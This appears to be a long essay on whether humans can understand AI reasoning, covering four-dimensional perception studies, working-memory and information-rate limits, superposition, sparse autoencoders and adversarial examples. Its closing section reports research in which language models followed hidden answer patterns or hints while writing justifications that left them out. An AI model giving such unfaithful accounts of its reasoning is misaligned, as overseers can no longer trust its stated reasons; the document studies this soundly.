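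*A case study on human learning of four-dimensional objects in virtual reality* (Wang, 2009) reports that people can learn to judge the true distance between two corners of a four-dimensional object, which includes their separation along the fourth axis, without handling the object. The evidence comes from one experienced observer, who only watched the objects on a screen.

Wang thought these tasks were too easy to settle the matter, because neither distance nor angle is a four-dimensional property. Even in a four-dimensional object, a distance is a single length and an angle lies in a flat plane. In 2014 she asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. A box measuring 2 by 3 by 4 has a volume of 24, and if it also extends 5 units along the fourth axis, it has a hypervolume of 120. The adults watched each object rotate and got no feedback. Their estimates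 rose with the true hypervolumes, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.73, and Wang concluded that people can represent four-dimensional space.

Frank published a commentary the same year, and Wang replied in *Stronger evidence for four-dimensional spatial representations*. They disagreed about whether judging hypervolume requires a four-dimensional representation. A correlation between people's estimates and the true hypervolume doesn't settle this, because a viewer who judged only an object's shadow would also tend to give higher estimates for objects with more hypervolume. If an object doubles in size in every direction, its hypervolume grows 16 times and the ordinary volume of its shadow grows 8 times. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to test whether people can still rank objects by hypervolume when the objects look equally big.

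### Solving the maze without picturing it

Ogmen and colleagues report that Wang also objected to the maze experiment, pointing out that a player could work out the way back by algebra, without any four-dimensional representation.

The algebra is surprisingly easy. When players turn a corner, whatever was directly behind them moves round to the side they turned towards. (A person who turns left has the corridor they came along on their left.) So a player can keep a running note of where the start is:

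| Move | Where the start is now |
|---|---|
| Walk 4 | 4 behind |
| Turn left, walk 5 | 5 behind, 4 left |
| Turn up, walk 3 | 3 behind, 4 left, 5 up |
| Turn hot, walk 6 | 6 behind, 4 left, 5 up, 3 hot |

The player has to remember four lengths and three turns, and the fourth direction is just one more word to remember. The player then aims the crosshairs using a little trigonometry or a good guess.

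Aflalo and Graziano say that their subjects' mental strategies are unknown, so the subjects may or may not have done anything like this. Aflalo and Graziano interpret the second fall in error as growing insight into the geometry, but the discovery of a rule would explain it at least as well, particularly for subject 3, whose error dropped abruptly at about the 30th maze.

The importance of Wang's objection depends on what the experiment was supposed to prove. Aflalo and Graziano wanted to know whether the brain navigates with a built-in map of three-dimensional space or with general rules that also apply to other spaces, and they favour the rules. A player who uses the running note is following a correct rule for four-dimensional space. This would support Aflalo and Graziano's view if the rule had become automatic, like a driver's sense of how wide the car is, but if players recited it to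 themselves, the experiment would show only that people can do simple bookkeeping. Players would not have to see anything four-dimensional in either case.

### Handling and watching hypercubes

Other experimenters have used the tesseract, which they usually call a hypercube. Just as a cube has six square sides, a hypercube has eight sides, each a cube. Ogmen and colleagues describe an experiment by Miwa, Sakai and Hashimoto in which each side had its own colour. Twelve people, about 20 years old on average, could spend up to three hours moving their viewpoint and watching how the projection changed. They then had to move through four-dimensional space to a series of checkpoints. One person dropped out, three did poorly, and eight got at least 70% right.

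In a second test, the same researchers showed people four views of a coloured hypercube and asked questions such as which colour was opposite green. Two of the twelve participants dropped out, three did poorly, and seven got at least 70% right. People normally solve the three-dimensional version by turning the cube in their mind. They might also be able to solve either version by elimination, because two opposite sides of a solid cube or hypercube can't both be seen at once from outside, so a view that shows both green and red rules out red.

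*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could see that a moving hypercube was keeping its shape. The shadow of a turning pencil gets longer and shorter, but people looking at the shadow can usually tell that the pencil is rigid. The three-dimensional projection of a turning hypercube also stretches and shrinks. Viewers wearing a virtual reality headset saw two turning wire-frame objects, one rigid and one changing shape, and had up to three seconds to choose the rigid one. Some trials used ordinary cubes and others used hypercubes.

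Six students took part, one of whom was also an author of the paper. He and colleagues excluded one student who scored 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other five did as follows:

| | Right with cubes | Right with hypercubes |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint fixed, side-to-side distortion | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Viewpoint fixed, in-and-out distortion | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Viewpoint fixed, up-and-down distortion | 61.8% | 71.8% |
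| Free to move the head, in-and-out distortion | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Free to move the head, up-and-down distortion | 96.6% | 92.3% |

Even slight head movements helped greatly, as Poincaré might have expected. The differences in accuracy between cubes and hypercubes were not statistically significant, so He and colleagues conclude that people did about as well with both. But an experiment with five people could detect only large differences. When the viewers could move their heads, they were 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate with hypercubes than with cubes, and significantly slower.

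The viewers may also have noticed the distortion itself, since it was in an ordinary direction that they could see. He and colleagues think the viewers were not just analysing three-dimensional shapes, because making the shapes more irregular did not affect their accuracy. But the viewers could still have used a clue in how the objects moved. They did not improve noticeably between sessions, which suggests that they were using an ability they already had rather than learning a new one.

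*Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning* (Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz, 2021) had a much larger sample of 70 people. Of these, 22 were experts, mostly staff and students from mathematics and physics departments, and the other 48 came from subjects without mathematics. Participants turned a hypercube with a controller in each hand, and each hand controlled three of the six independent angles of a four-dimensional rotation. Everyone took two tests, spent ten minutes playing with a hypercube, and took the tests again.

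In one test, experts and laypeople had to pick out true hypercubes from 50 shapes, half of which were impossible. Before the ten minutes, 61% of the shapes that experts accepted were real hypercubes, compared with 57% for laypeople, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, the figures rose to 74% for experts and 64% for laypeople. In the other test, people had eight minutes to rotate hypercubes to match as many as eight targets. The experts' average rose from 3.05 to 3.82, while the laypeople's hardly changed (2.85 to 2.94).

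Knowing the mathematics did not at first help the experts much to recognise a hypercube, but it seems to have helped them learn to. No group took the tests twice without the ten minutes of play, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at the tests rather than the play. Even one of the experts said they had "no idea how to do it" and simply tried one axis after another.

*The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, describes a pilot experiment that separates learning a space from learning an object. People saw flat pictures of four-dimensional shapes built from several tesseracts and had to say whether two pictures showed the same shape or mirror images. This is demanding because they have to rotate one shape mentally to compare it with the other. When the shapes and viewpoints kept changing, people without feedback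 did little better than chance, and feedback made them reliably better. When they saw a single familiar shape throughout, they got nearly everything right even without feedback.

That result weakens the case that practice gives people a general sense of four-dimensional space, because a person who had one should be able to use it on a new shape. People who know a single shape well may instead have learned what that shape looks like from various angles. The improvement with feedback on random shapes is better evidence for a general sense, though feedback also helps people discover shortcuts.

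### Doing the task and seeing in four dimensions

Ogmen and colleagues compare these experiments with much older ones in which people wore glasses that turned everything upside down. The wearers were clumsy at first, but with practice some could ride a bicycle through city streets. Their movements had adapted, but the world generally still looked upside down to them. A good score in a four-dimensional maze therefore does not necessarily mean that the player sees four dimensions.

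People's own accounts suggest that they can learn to solve a four-dimensional maze without understanding four-dimensional space. In *4D Exploring System for Intuitive Understanding of 4D Space*, Igarashi and Sawada (2023) gave ten science students a short maze made of five hypercubes in a row. The students had to solve it in under a minute three consecutive times. All ten eventually did, the fastest after 182 seconds and the slowest after 3,524 (nearly an hour). When asked afterwards whether they felt they understood four-dimensional space, all ten said no.

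Such reports are not very reliable, however. In a smaller preliminary study by Collins and colleagues, 22 people rated how well they knew what a hypercube was. Their median rating rose from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale after they watched a short explanatory video, before they handled anything. They may well have learned what the word meant, but the video is very unlikely to have enabled them to perceive a hypercube.

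He and his colleagues call their finding "3 1/2 D perception" because viewers seemed to extract four-dimensional information without having a complete four-dimensional experience. They compare it with seeing depth in a perspective drawing, which is much less vivid than seeing it through a headset. *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure* makes the bolder claim that a flat line drawing of a hypercube can give direct insight into the fourth dimension. A drawing of an ordinary cube tends to flip, so that the front face suddenly becomes the back. The hypercube drawing can flip between as many as 28 three-dimensional interpretations, each of which matches a local view of the real hypercube. But the viewer still sees one solid after another, much as the Square saw one circle after another and had to infer the Sphere.

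Most of these experiments were also very small. The maze experiment, the two sets of judgements that Ogmen and colleagues review, the checkpoint experiment and the rigidity experiment had 30 participants in total. This is less of a problem than it would be in a drug trial, because one person who can do something is enough to refute the claim that no human can, provided that the test is sound. Subject 3's results are strong evidence that at least one person, after less than two hours of play, could combine four perpendicular lengths and point in the right direction.

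These samples are too small to show how many people could do this, or why some people succeed and others don't. One of the five maze players never beat the three-dimensional benchmark, and three of the twelve people in the checkpoint experiment did poorly. Ogmen and colleagues mention that some people may need longer or different training, that only some people may be able to do it at all, and that people may lose the ability in early childhood. Most of the volunteers were college students, so the experiments provide little evidence about children.

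The results are evidence against a strict version of step 1 in the argument about AI, according to which people can reason spatially in at most three dimensions. They are much weaker evidence that people can gain what Boudry and colleagues call imaginative understanding of a fourth dimension. Brain scans might eventually help, and Ogmen and colleagues suggest testing whether activity in the areas that represent three-dimensional space can predict what people report about four-dimensional displays.

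### Why four dimensions say little about thousands

Every display in these experiments starts from a three-dimensional scene and uses colour, time or movement to show one extra number. This method becomes impractical as more dimensions are added. If a viewer steps through an object at ten positions along each extra dimension, a four-dimensional object takes ten three-dimensional slices. A ten-dimensional object takes 10⁷ slices, which would take 116 days to view at one a second without a break. A thousand-dimensional object would take 10⁹⁹⁷ slices.

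The number of independent rotations also grows with the number of dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, one for each pair of axes, which gives 3 in ordinary space, 6 in four dimensions, 45 in ten and 499,500 in a thousand. Subject 1 needed more than five hours of play to get used to the six rotations in four dimensions.

The running note for the maze extends to more dimensions much more easily. In a maze with a thousand directions, whatever was behind a player still moves round to the side they turn towards, and a computer could easily keep the note. A person could keep it on paper, but nobody could hold a thousand lengths in their head. So if the players succeeded by calculating, their method works in any number of dimensions, provided they can write the numbers down. If they succeeded by something more like seeing, these experiments give no reason to expect it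 to work even in five dimensions.

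## Measurements of how much people can take in and hold in mind

Most adults can hold about four separate items in mind at once. A maze player who keeps a running note of the way back has four lengths to remember, which is about at this limit. Psychologists have been measuring the limit since the 1950s, and it is the best evidence for step 1 of the argument about AI. More recently, two neuroscientists have also estimated a limit on how fast people can take in and use information.

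### From seven items to about four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that people can hold seven items in mind, give or take two. His unit was the chunk, which is anything a person already knows as a single thing. The letters *c*, *a* and *t* are three chunks to someone who can't read English and one chunk to someone who can.

Later psychologists lowered the number. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, by Halford, Wilson and Phillips, reviews several studies that point to about four. Donald Broadbent, for example, noticed that people tend to recall things in groups of about three, and suspected that Miller's seven was the combined output of two systems. Nelson Cowan, the psychologist best known for the lower figure, puts the limit at three to five chunks. He and Zhijian Chen taught people pairs of words and then tested their memory for lists, making them repeat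 "the" so that they could not rehearse silently. The participants remembered about three units, whether single words or learned pairs, so they remembered twice as many words with pairs.

Practice can produce much bigger chunks. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student with an ordinary memory who practised repeating back strings of digits. After about 230 hours he could repeat 79 digits, up from 7. He was a keen runner, and he remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the psychologists switched to letters, he could manage only about six, so practice had enlarged his chunks of digits but not his working memory.

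People can also chunk ideas. Speed relates three quantities, since it is distance divided by time, but a driver reads it as the position of one needle. Physicists use speed to define acceleration, and acceleration to define force, and as Halford and colleagues point out, nobody has to relate more than four things at any stage. But while people treat a chunk as one thing, they can't see how the quantities in it are related. The needle doesn't show how the speed would change if the same trip took twice as long, so the driver has to go back to distance and time to work that out.

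People also get around the limit by solving a problem in steps. Counting a box of peas, for example, takes a long time but very little working memory.

### An experiment with cakes

Problems are harder to take in steps when their variables interact. If people prefer fresh cake to frozen cake, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, freshness and flavour have a two-way interaction. In a three-way interaction, another variable changes the size of that difference. Suppose people give eight cakes these ratings out of ten:

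| | Fresh | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate, plain | 6 | 5 |
| Carrot, plain | 8 | 4 |
| Chocolate, iced | 7 | 5 |
| Carrot, iced | 9 | 6 |

A reader can feel the load by trying to decide, without writing anything down, whether this description is right: people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, and icing increases this difference between the flavours.

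The last part is wrong. The strength of the preference for fresh cake differs between the flavours by

plain: (8 − 4) − (6 − 5) = 3

iced: (9 − 6) − (7 − 5) = 1

so icing makes the difference smaller. The hard part is to keep hold of the 3 while working out the 1, and to remember what each of them was a difference between.

Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain gave problems of this kind, drawn as bar graphs, to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience of interpreting such data. The participants chose the wording that matched each graph. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports that accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and that performance on a five-way interaction was at chance. The number of bars does not explain the fall, because the researchers compared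 each four-way problem, which had 16 bars, with a pair of three-way problems, which had 8 bars each. According to a University of Queensland announcement (2005), people's confidence dropped too, and an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision.

Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave similar cake problems to 86 students who knew little about interactions. The students got 84% of the paired three-way problems right, taking an average of 52 seconds, and 72% of the four-way problems, taking an average of 65 seconds. This confirms that four-way interactions are harder, but the students still did far better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so the original experiment's five-way result is still based on 30 people.

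Even the number four depends on how the variables are counted. Halford, Wilson and Phillips had argued that people can relate about four variables at once, and by their count a three-way interaction already has four, because they count the rating as well as the cake's three properties. The wording of the 2005 problems encouraged people to merge the rating with one of the properties into a single "preference for fresh cakes". Counted that way, a four-way interaction has only four variables, but the experimenters did some of the chunking through their wording.

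Anyone with a pencil can also easily split the arithmetic into steps. A three-way interaction takes seven subtractions and a five-way one takes 31, and a person could do them all while thinking about no more than two numbers at a time. They would get the right answer but might still struggle to explain what it meant about cakes.

### Objections to the theory

Relational complexity theory, which underlies these experiments, measures the difficulty of a mental step by how many variables a person has to relate in that step. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone complained that the theory is too flexible. If people succeed at a task with eight variables, a defender of the theory can always say that they must have chunked some of the variables or done the task in steps. He called these "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies".

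Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* that their theory limits such excuses, above all because people cannot interpret interacting variables one at a time. They add that the theory predicted the effects of complexity on some tasks, including a balance-scale task, before anyone had observed them. *Planning Following Stroke* describes later principles for estimating complexity, which require sound knowledge of how people perform the task.

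A puzzle from John Sweller, another psychologist, shows why that knowledge matters. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Numbering the days from Sunday as 1 turns this into

*x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6

so *x* is 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday. The equation is easy and the question is maddening, although they have the same structure. Sweller held that problems with the same structure have the same relational complexity. The reply was that people have already learned to solve equations in small steps. To solve the puzzle in words they have to devise the steps themselves, and for that they first need to see how the whole thing fits together.

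Chalmers and McGonigle objected that people often don't need to combine facts. Animals, even pigeons, that have learned to choose A over B, B over C and so on often choose B over D the first time they see that pair. Halford, Wilson and Phillips accept this, but they say the pigeons rely on learned preferences, which work only for a narrow range of tasks. Someone who hears once that John is smarter than Stan and that Tom is smarter than John has to combine the two facts to put all three in order.

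*Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that, besides relating variables, people may have to remember unrelated information for later in the task. Hansell, Halford and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, tested 787 people and found a correlation of 0.48 between relational task scores and working memory scores. Correcting for the unreliability of the tests would raise this to roughly 0.64, so the two abilities overlap but are not the same. The amount by which added complexity reduces accuracy also varies. *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together* reports a reduction of 30–40% in an earlier study that used one kind of puzzle, but only 10–20% in its own experiment with a different task.

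Klaus Oberauer and others propose that the limit comes from people's trouble keeping track of which item fills which role. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* gives the example of comparing a mountain and a molehill, which requires attaching "larger" to one and "smaller" to the other. This would explain why the cake problem is hard even though all eight numbers stay on the page.

Pascual-Leone's complaint has some merit, because the theory can't be used to predict how hard a problem is until someone has found out how people solve it. Pessimists face the same difficulty if they argue that people can't understand a piece of AI reasoning because it relates twenty variables. They would have to show that nobody could chunk the variables or deal with a few at a time.

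### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The 20 answers in a game of Twenty Questions can therefore provide 20 bits, enough to pick out one thing from about a million.

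Their main example is typing. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second, and an average word has about five characters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry nearly 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

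Slow fingers don't seem to be the explanation. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so studying one for 5.5 seconds and remembering it means taking in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. Some of the other figures that Zheng and Meister collect are a good deal higher:

| Activity | Bits per second |
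|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp lights | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (average of 17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The object recognition figure comes from an experiment where people saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two. Picking one noun out of a thousand takes 10 bits, so two nouns in half a second is 40 bits a second. This may be too high, because the viewers could keep thinking after the drawings vanished. The speech figure may also be too high, because it ignores some of the redundancy in language. "About 10" loosely summarizes a table with a tenfold range, although a factor of ten hardly matters beside a gap of a hundred million.

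The figure of a billion bits a second comes from the cones in one eye. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with noise of about 1 millivolt, and can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula from information theory turns this into about 270 bits a second per cone, or 1.6 billion for six million cones. The cones could reach this maximum only with ideal input. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive similar light, so their signals largely repeat one another. Zheng and Meister discount the predictability of English when they calculate the typist's rate, but not the predictability of scenes when they calculate the eye's. A fairer comparison would narrow the gap but still leave it enormous. Even the optic nerve, which receives a compressed version of the cones' signals, can carry about 100 million bits a second.

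The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the figure of 10 bits leaves out what the nervous system does without awareness, such as keeping a person upright or recovering from a stumble. He argued that counting those signals would give a much higher rate.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mostly in reply to the suggestion that the brain stores far more than people can report. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical. Even if the kittens' brains learned this perfectly, narrowing the possible angles from 180 degrees to 40 amounts to only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable answer about storage, but it doesn't address signals that the body uses briefly and then discards, as when someone stumbles.

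*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. When a skilled solver turns one face of a Rubik's cube, the measure counts the choice of which face to turn, but not the many small adjustments of muscles and fingers, because they all serve that one choice. On this reading, 10 bits per second is the rate at which people make choices that affect the outcome, and the body does much more to carry them out. Jiang leaves open whether the brain also has a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour.

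People who explain or check reasoning are mostly making deliberate choices, so the slow rate matters for understanding AI. But the rate measures the result of a judgement, and the judgement can depend on far more information. Someone who recognises a friend in a crowd uses a large part of an image to produce one name. A researcher looking at a good graph of a model's behaviour can also use much more than 10 bits of input per second of thought.

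### Reading every parameter

Some AI models have about a trillion parameters, meaning weights and other adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Someone who read them at 10 bits a second without stopping would need

1.6 × 10¹³ / 10 = 1.6 × 10¹² seconds

or about 50,000 years. At 50 bits a second, the highest rate in the table, it would still take about 10,000 years. The same number of bits could pass through the cones of one eye in under three hours, and the viewer would be none the wiser.

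The time needed to read every part of a system is weak evidence about whether people can understand it, because nobody understands a system that way. Zheng and Meister put an upper limit of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits on the information needed to describe all the connections in a human brain. Reading that much would take 1.6 million years, but people can explain their reasons to one another in a short conversation. It helps that, as Jiang notes, a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. People may share less with an AI model, so explaining its reasoning may take more words.

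People have time to read a long explanation. A 500-page textbook has about 1.25 million characters. At 1 bit per character and 10 bits a second, reading it takes about 35 hours, so a student who reads for 1,000 hours a year could finish 28 such books. The 50,000 years needed to read a model's list of parameters would therefore matter only if the model had no useful description much shorter than that list, and reading speed is no evidence that it lacks one.

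### What people can learn with time

Experimenters who test working memory in the laboratory deliberately prevent learning. They use unfamiliar material so that participants cannot rely on chunks they already have, and they often prevent rehearsal too. This is the right way to measure how much a person can hold in mind at once, but it is a poor guide to what the same person could understand after a year of study. A physicist uses the idea of force as one item, though it would be far too much for a beginner to take in all at once.

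This also makes it difficult to put a number on *B*, the human limit on a single step in the definition of understanding from *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*. A chunk can contain almost anything a person has learned, so even if *B* were set at four chunks, an obvious candidate, a step that is too complex for someone now may become manageable as they learn more. Halford and colleagues call four a soft limit, partly because most studies give a range of values.

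Pencil and paper can take over some of the storage, as they do in long multiplication, but working memory still affects what people can discover for themselves. Halford and colleagues argue that a person has to represent the structure of a problem before they can devise a way to split it up. If the structure is too big, they need someone to teach them the steps. Most people who can do long multiplication would never have invented it. Similarly, people might be able to follow a piece of AI reasoning once somebody had divided it into manageable steps, even if they could not have found those steps by studying the model's answers.

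Someone who learns to recognise and name a pattern that an AI model uses can think about it as a single chunk, but may have no way to break it down when it gives a strange result. Chunking ideas in physics doesn't carry this risk. A driver, for example, can break speed down into distance and time.

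## Comparisons between human and AI representations

Before anyone can learn a pattern that an AI model uses, someone has to find it in the model's vectors. This is difficult partly because models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

### Three features in two numbers

Suppose a model has to record whether a text is in French, whether it is about chess and whether it contains a recipe, but has only two numbers to do it with. Two numbers fix a point on a page, so the model can give each feature its own direction on the page, at 120 degrees to the other two:

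French: (1, 0)

chess: (−0.5, 0.87)

recipe: (−0.5, −0.87)

The model stores a text by adding up the directions of the text's features. It reads a feature back by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing the total with zero if it is negative.

| The text | Stored numbers | French, chess, recipe: totals | After replacing negatives |
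|---|---|---|---|
| In French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| In French, about chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| In French, about chess, with a recipe | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, it is recovered perfectly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. If each feature appears independently in one text in 100, two or more appear together in only about 3 texts in 10,000, compared with half of all texts if each feature appears in half of them. The arrangement therefore suits rare features, and most features of text, such as being about chess, are rare.

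Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features in two numbers. A network kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but stored more than two when they were rare, even though the stored features then interfered with one another. The interference is weaker in longer vectors, because the features' directions can be nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues suspect that real networks do the same on a large scale, but they say it is very unclear how much of their result carries over.

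They care about features because people can reason about a model that splits into them "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". Step 4 of the argument about AI assumes that people cannot do this.

### How well sparse autoencoders separate features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It turns a model's vector **x** into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector by adding up directions **d**:

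**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

In the standard version, training keeps the following total as low as possible, where λ sets how heavily to penalise the use of many entries:

(error in rebuilding **x**)² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

Researchers hope that each direction is one of the model's features. People or another AI model interpret and name an entry by looking at the texts that give it a large value. Early autoencoders had entries for DNA sequences and legal language, and researchers later applied the method to large models such as GPT-4.

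An autoencoder entry with a sensible name may not be a feature that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial vectors built from known features. Each vector had 100 numbers and mixed about 20 features out of a possible 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three of the designs found only 7–9% of the features and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. When every feature was equally common, the results depended heavily on the design, with the best finding 99.9% of the features and another finding only 3 of the 3,200.

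Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test for real models. They trained ordinary autoencoders on vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with versions in which some parts were set to random values and largely prevented from learning.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the vectors | 0.85 | 0.79 |
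| Having entries that people can interpret | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a precise change to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In one of the partly random versions, directions could move as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of 0.02. A near-tie with this version therefore doesn't show that trained autoencoders find no real features. But versions with completely fixed directions were also competitive, so researchers evidently can't use these tests to tell whether an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

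Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) worry more generally, in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, that people who build a simplified stand-in for a model often supply the concepts themselves and then mistake them for the model's. An autoencoder is open to this mistake because it produces a list with few active entries whether or not the model works that way.

### Which object is the odd one out

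Another approach is to give people and networks the same task and compare the dimensions behind their choices. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used 4.7 million judgements in which a person picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects. The Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way humans do?*, gives the example of a guitar, an elephant and a chair.

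The network was VGG-16, which its makers had trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. To get its choices, the researchers calculated the similarity between its vectors for each pair in a set of three images, and counted the image left out of the most similar pair as the choice. They did this for 20 million sets. A program then gave every object a list of numbers, mostly zeros, and adjusted the lists until they predicted the choices, with separate lists for people and for the network.

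Describing people's similarity judgments took 68 dimensions, and describing the network's took 70, although the network's vectors have 4,096 numbers. The program that found these dimensions started with 150 and could only remove some, so it could not have found more. Raters who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or the network could say what kind of property it reflected, except for 5 of the human dimensions and 6 of the network's, which they were unsure about.

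Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is or what people know about it, such as being food or an animal. The network had many more dimensions that concerned how an object looks, such as being round, green or stringy, or that combined appearance with meaning.

Even human and network dimensions with the same name differed. In an earlier version of the paper, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) report a correlation of about 0.8 for the best-matched pairs of dimensions, and 0.55 for the two sets of similarities overall. The network had what looked like an "animal" dimension. The researchers used two common checks, finding which parts of a picture affected the dimension and generating pictures that raised it, and both supported the label. But when they compared it directly with the human dimension, they found that some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh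 scored high. Anyone who names the entries of a sparse autoencoder by looking at the top examples could mislabel them in the same way.

VGG-16 dates from 2014 and was trained only to classify photographs. The representations in CLIP, which was trained on images with their captions, were also weighted towards visual properties, but less so. The difference from humans may therefore reflect what these networks were trained on as much as how machines represent things in general.

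### How many dimensions "cat" has

People and networks differ much more in which images they classify as cats. Researchers have known for over a decade that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make a network label a cat as a truck. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains this by the size of the set of images that a network confidently puts in each category.

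They worked mostly with tiny colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each of which is a list of 3,072 numbers. To sample the images that a network accepts as cats, they started from random noise and repeatedly nudged the pixels in whatever direction raised the network's probability for "cat", until it passed 90%. The results still look like noise to a person. After collecting many of them, they measured how many directions the images varied in, using the variances λ that principal component analysis gives:

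dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in the rest, this gives 3² / 3 = 3. For height and arm span, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1, it gives 4 / 3.62 = 1.1, which fits the idea that the two measurements are mostly one number. Salvatore and colleagues applied the formula both to the images that networks accept and to real photographs from the same categories:

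| | Photographs | Images the network accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny images, ordinary network | about 10 | about 3,060 of 3,072 |
| Tiny images, networks most resistant to tampering | about 10 | about 250 |
| Larger images, ordinary network | about 20 | over 130,000 of 150,528 |

A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20 for the tiny photographs and at least 500 for the images that the ordinary network accepts. Across 18 networks, the harder ones to fool had smaller sets. In the most resistant networks, the sets for a few categories were small enough that the samples started to look like horses, dogs and deer.

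Salvatore and colleagues treat the photographs as the human set, but people would also recognize cats in cartoons, in embroidery and in photographs taken through a dirty window. The network's sample also came from a search that started in noise, whereas the human sample came from cameras. If the researchers had built the network's set from photographs that it labels correctly, its figure would also have been about 10. The ratio of 3,060 to 10 is therefore not a fair measure of the gap. However, the network is confident about images in which nobody would see a cat.

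The figures also don't show that the network's concept of a cat is complicated. The rule "accept any image whose average brightness is above half" depends on a single number, yet the images it accepts vary in all 3,072 directions because it puts no other limit on them. A very simple rule can therefore accept a huge set of images. When Salvatore and colleagues ran their search on CLIP, the meaningless caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom". The result is a good reason not to trust a network outside its training conditions, but it gives little support to step 3's claim that the network uses high-dimensional concepts.

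### Whether written reasoning gives access

Unlike image classifiers, language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary words. The text a model writes before its answer is called the chain of thought. Each word becomes input for the next, so the model can keep intermediate results there, much as a child does when multiplying on paper. But much of the calculation happens in the model's vectors, and the text may leave it out.

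In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

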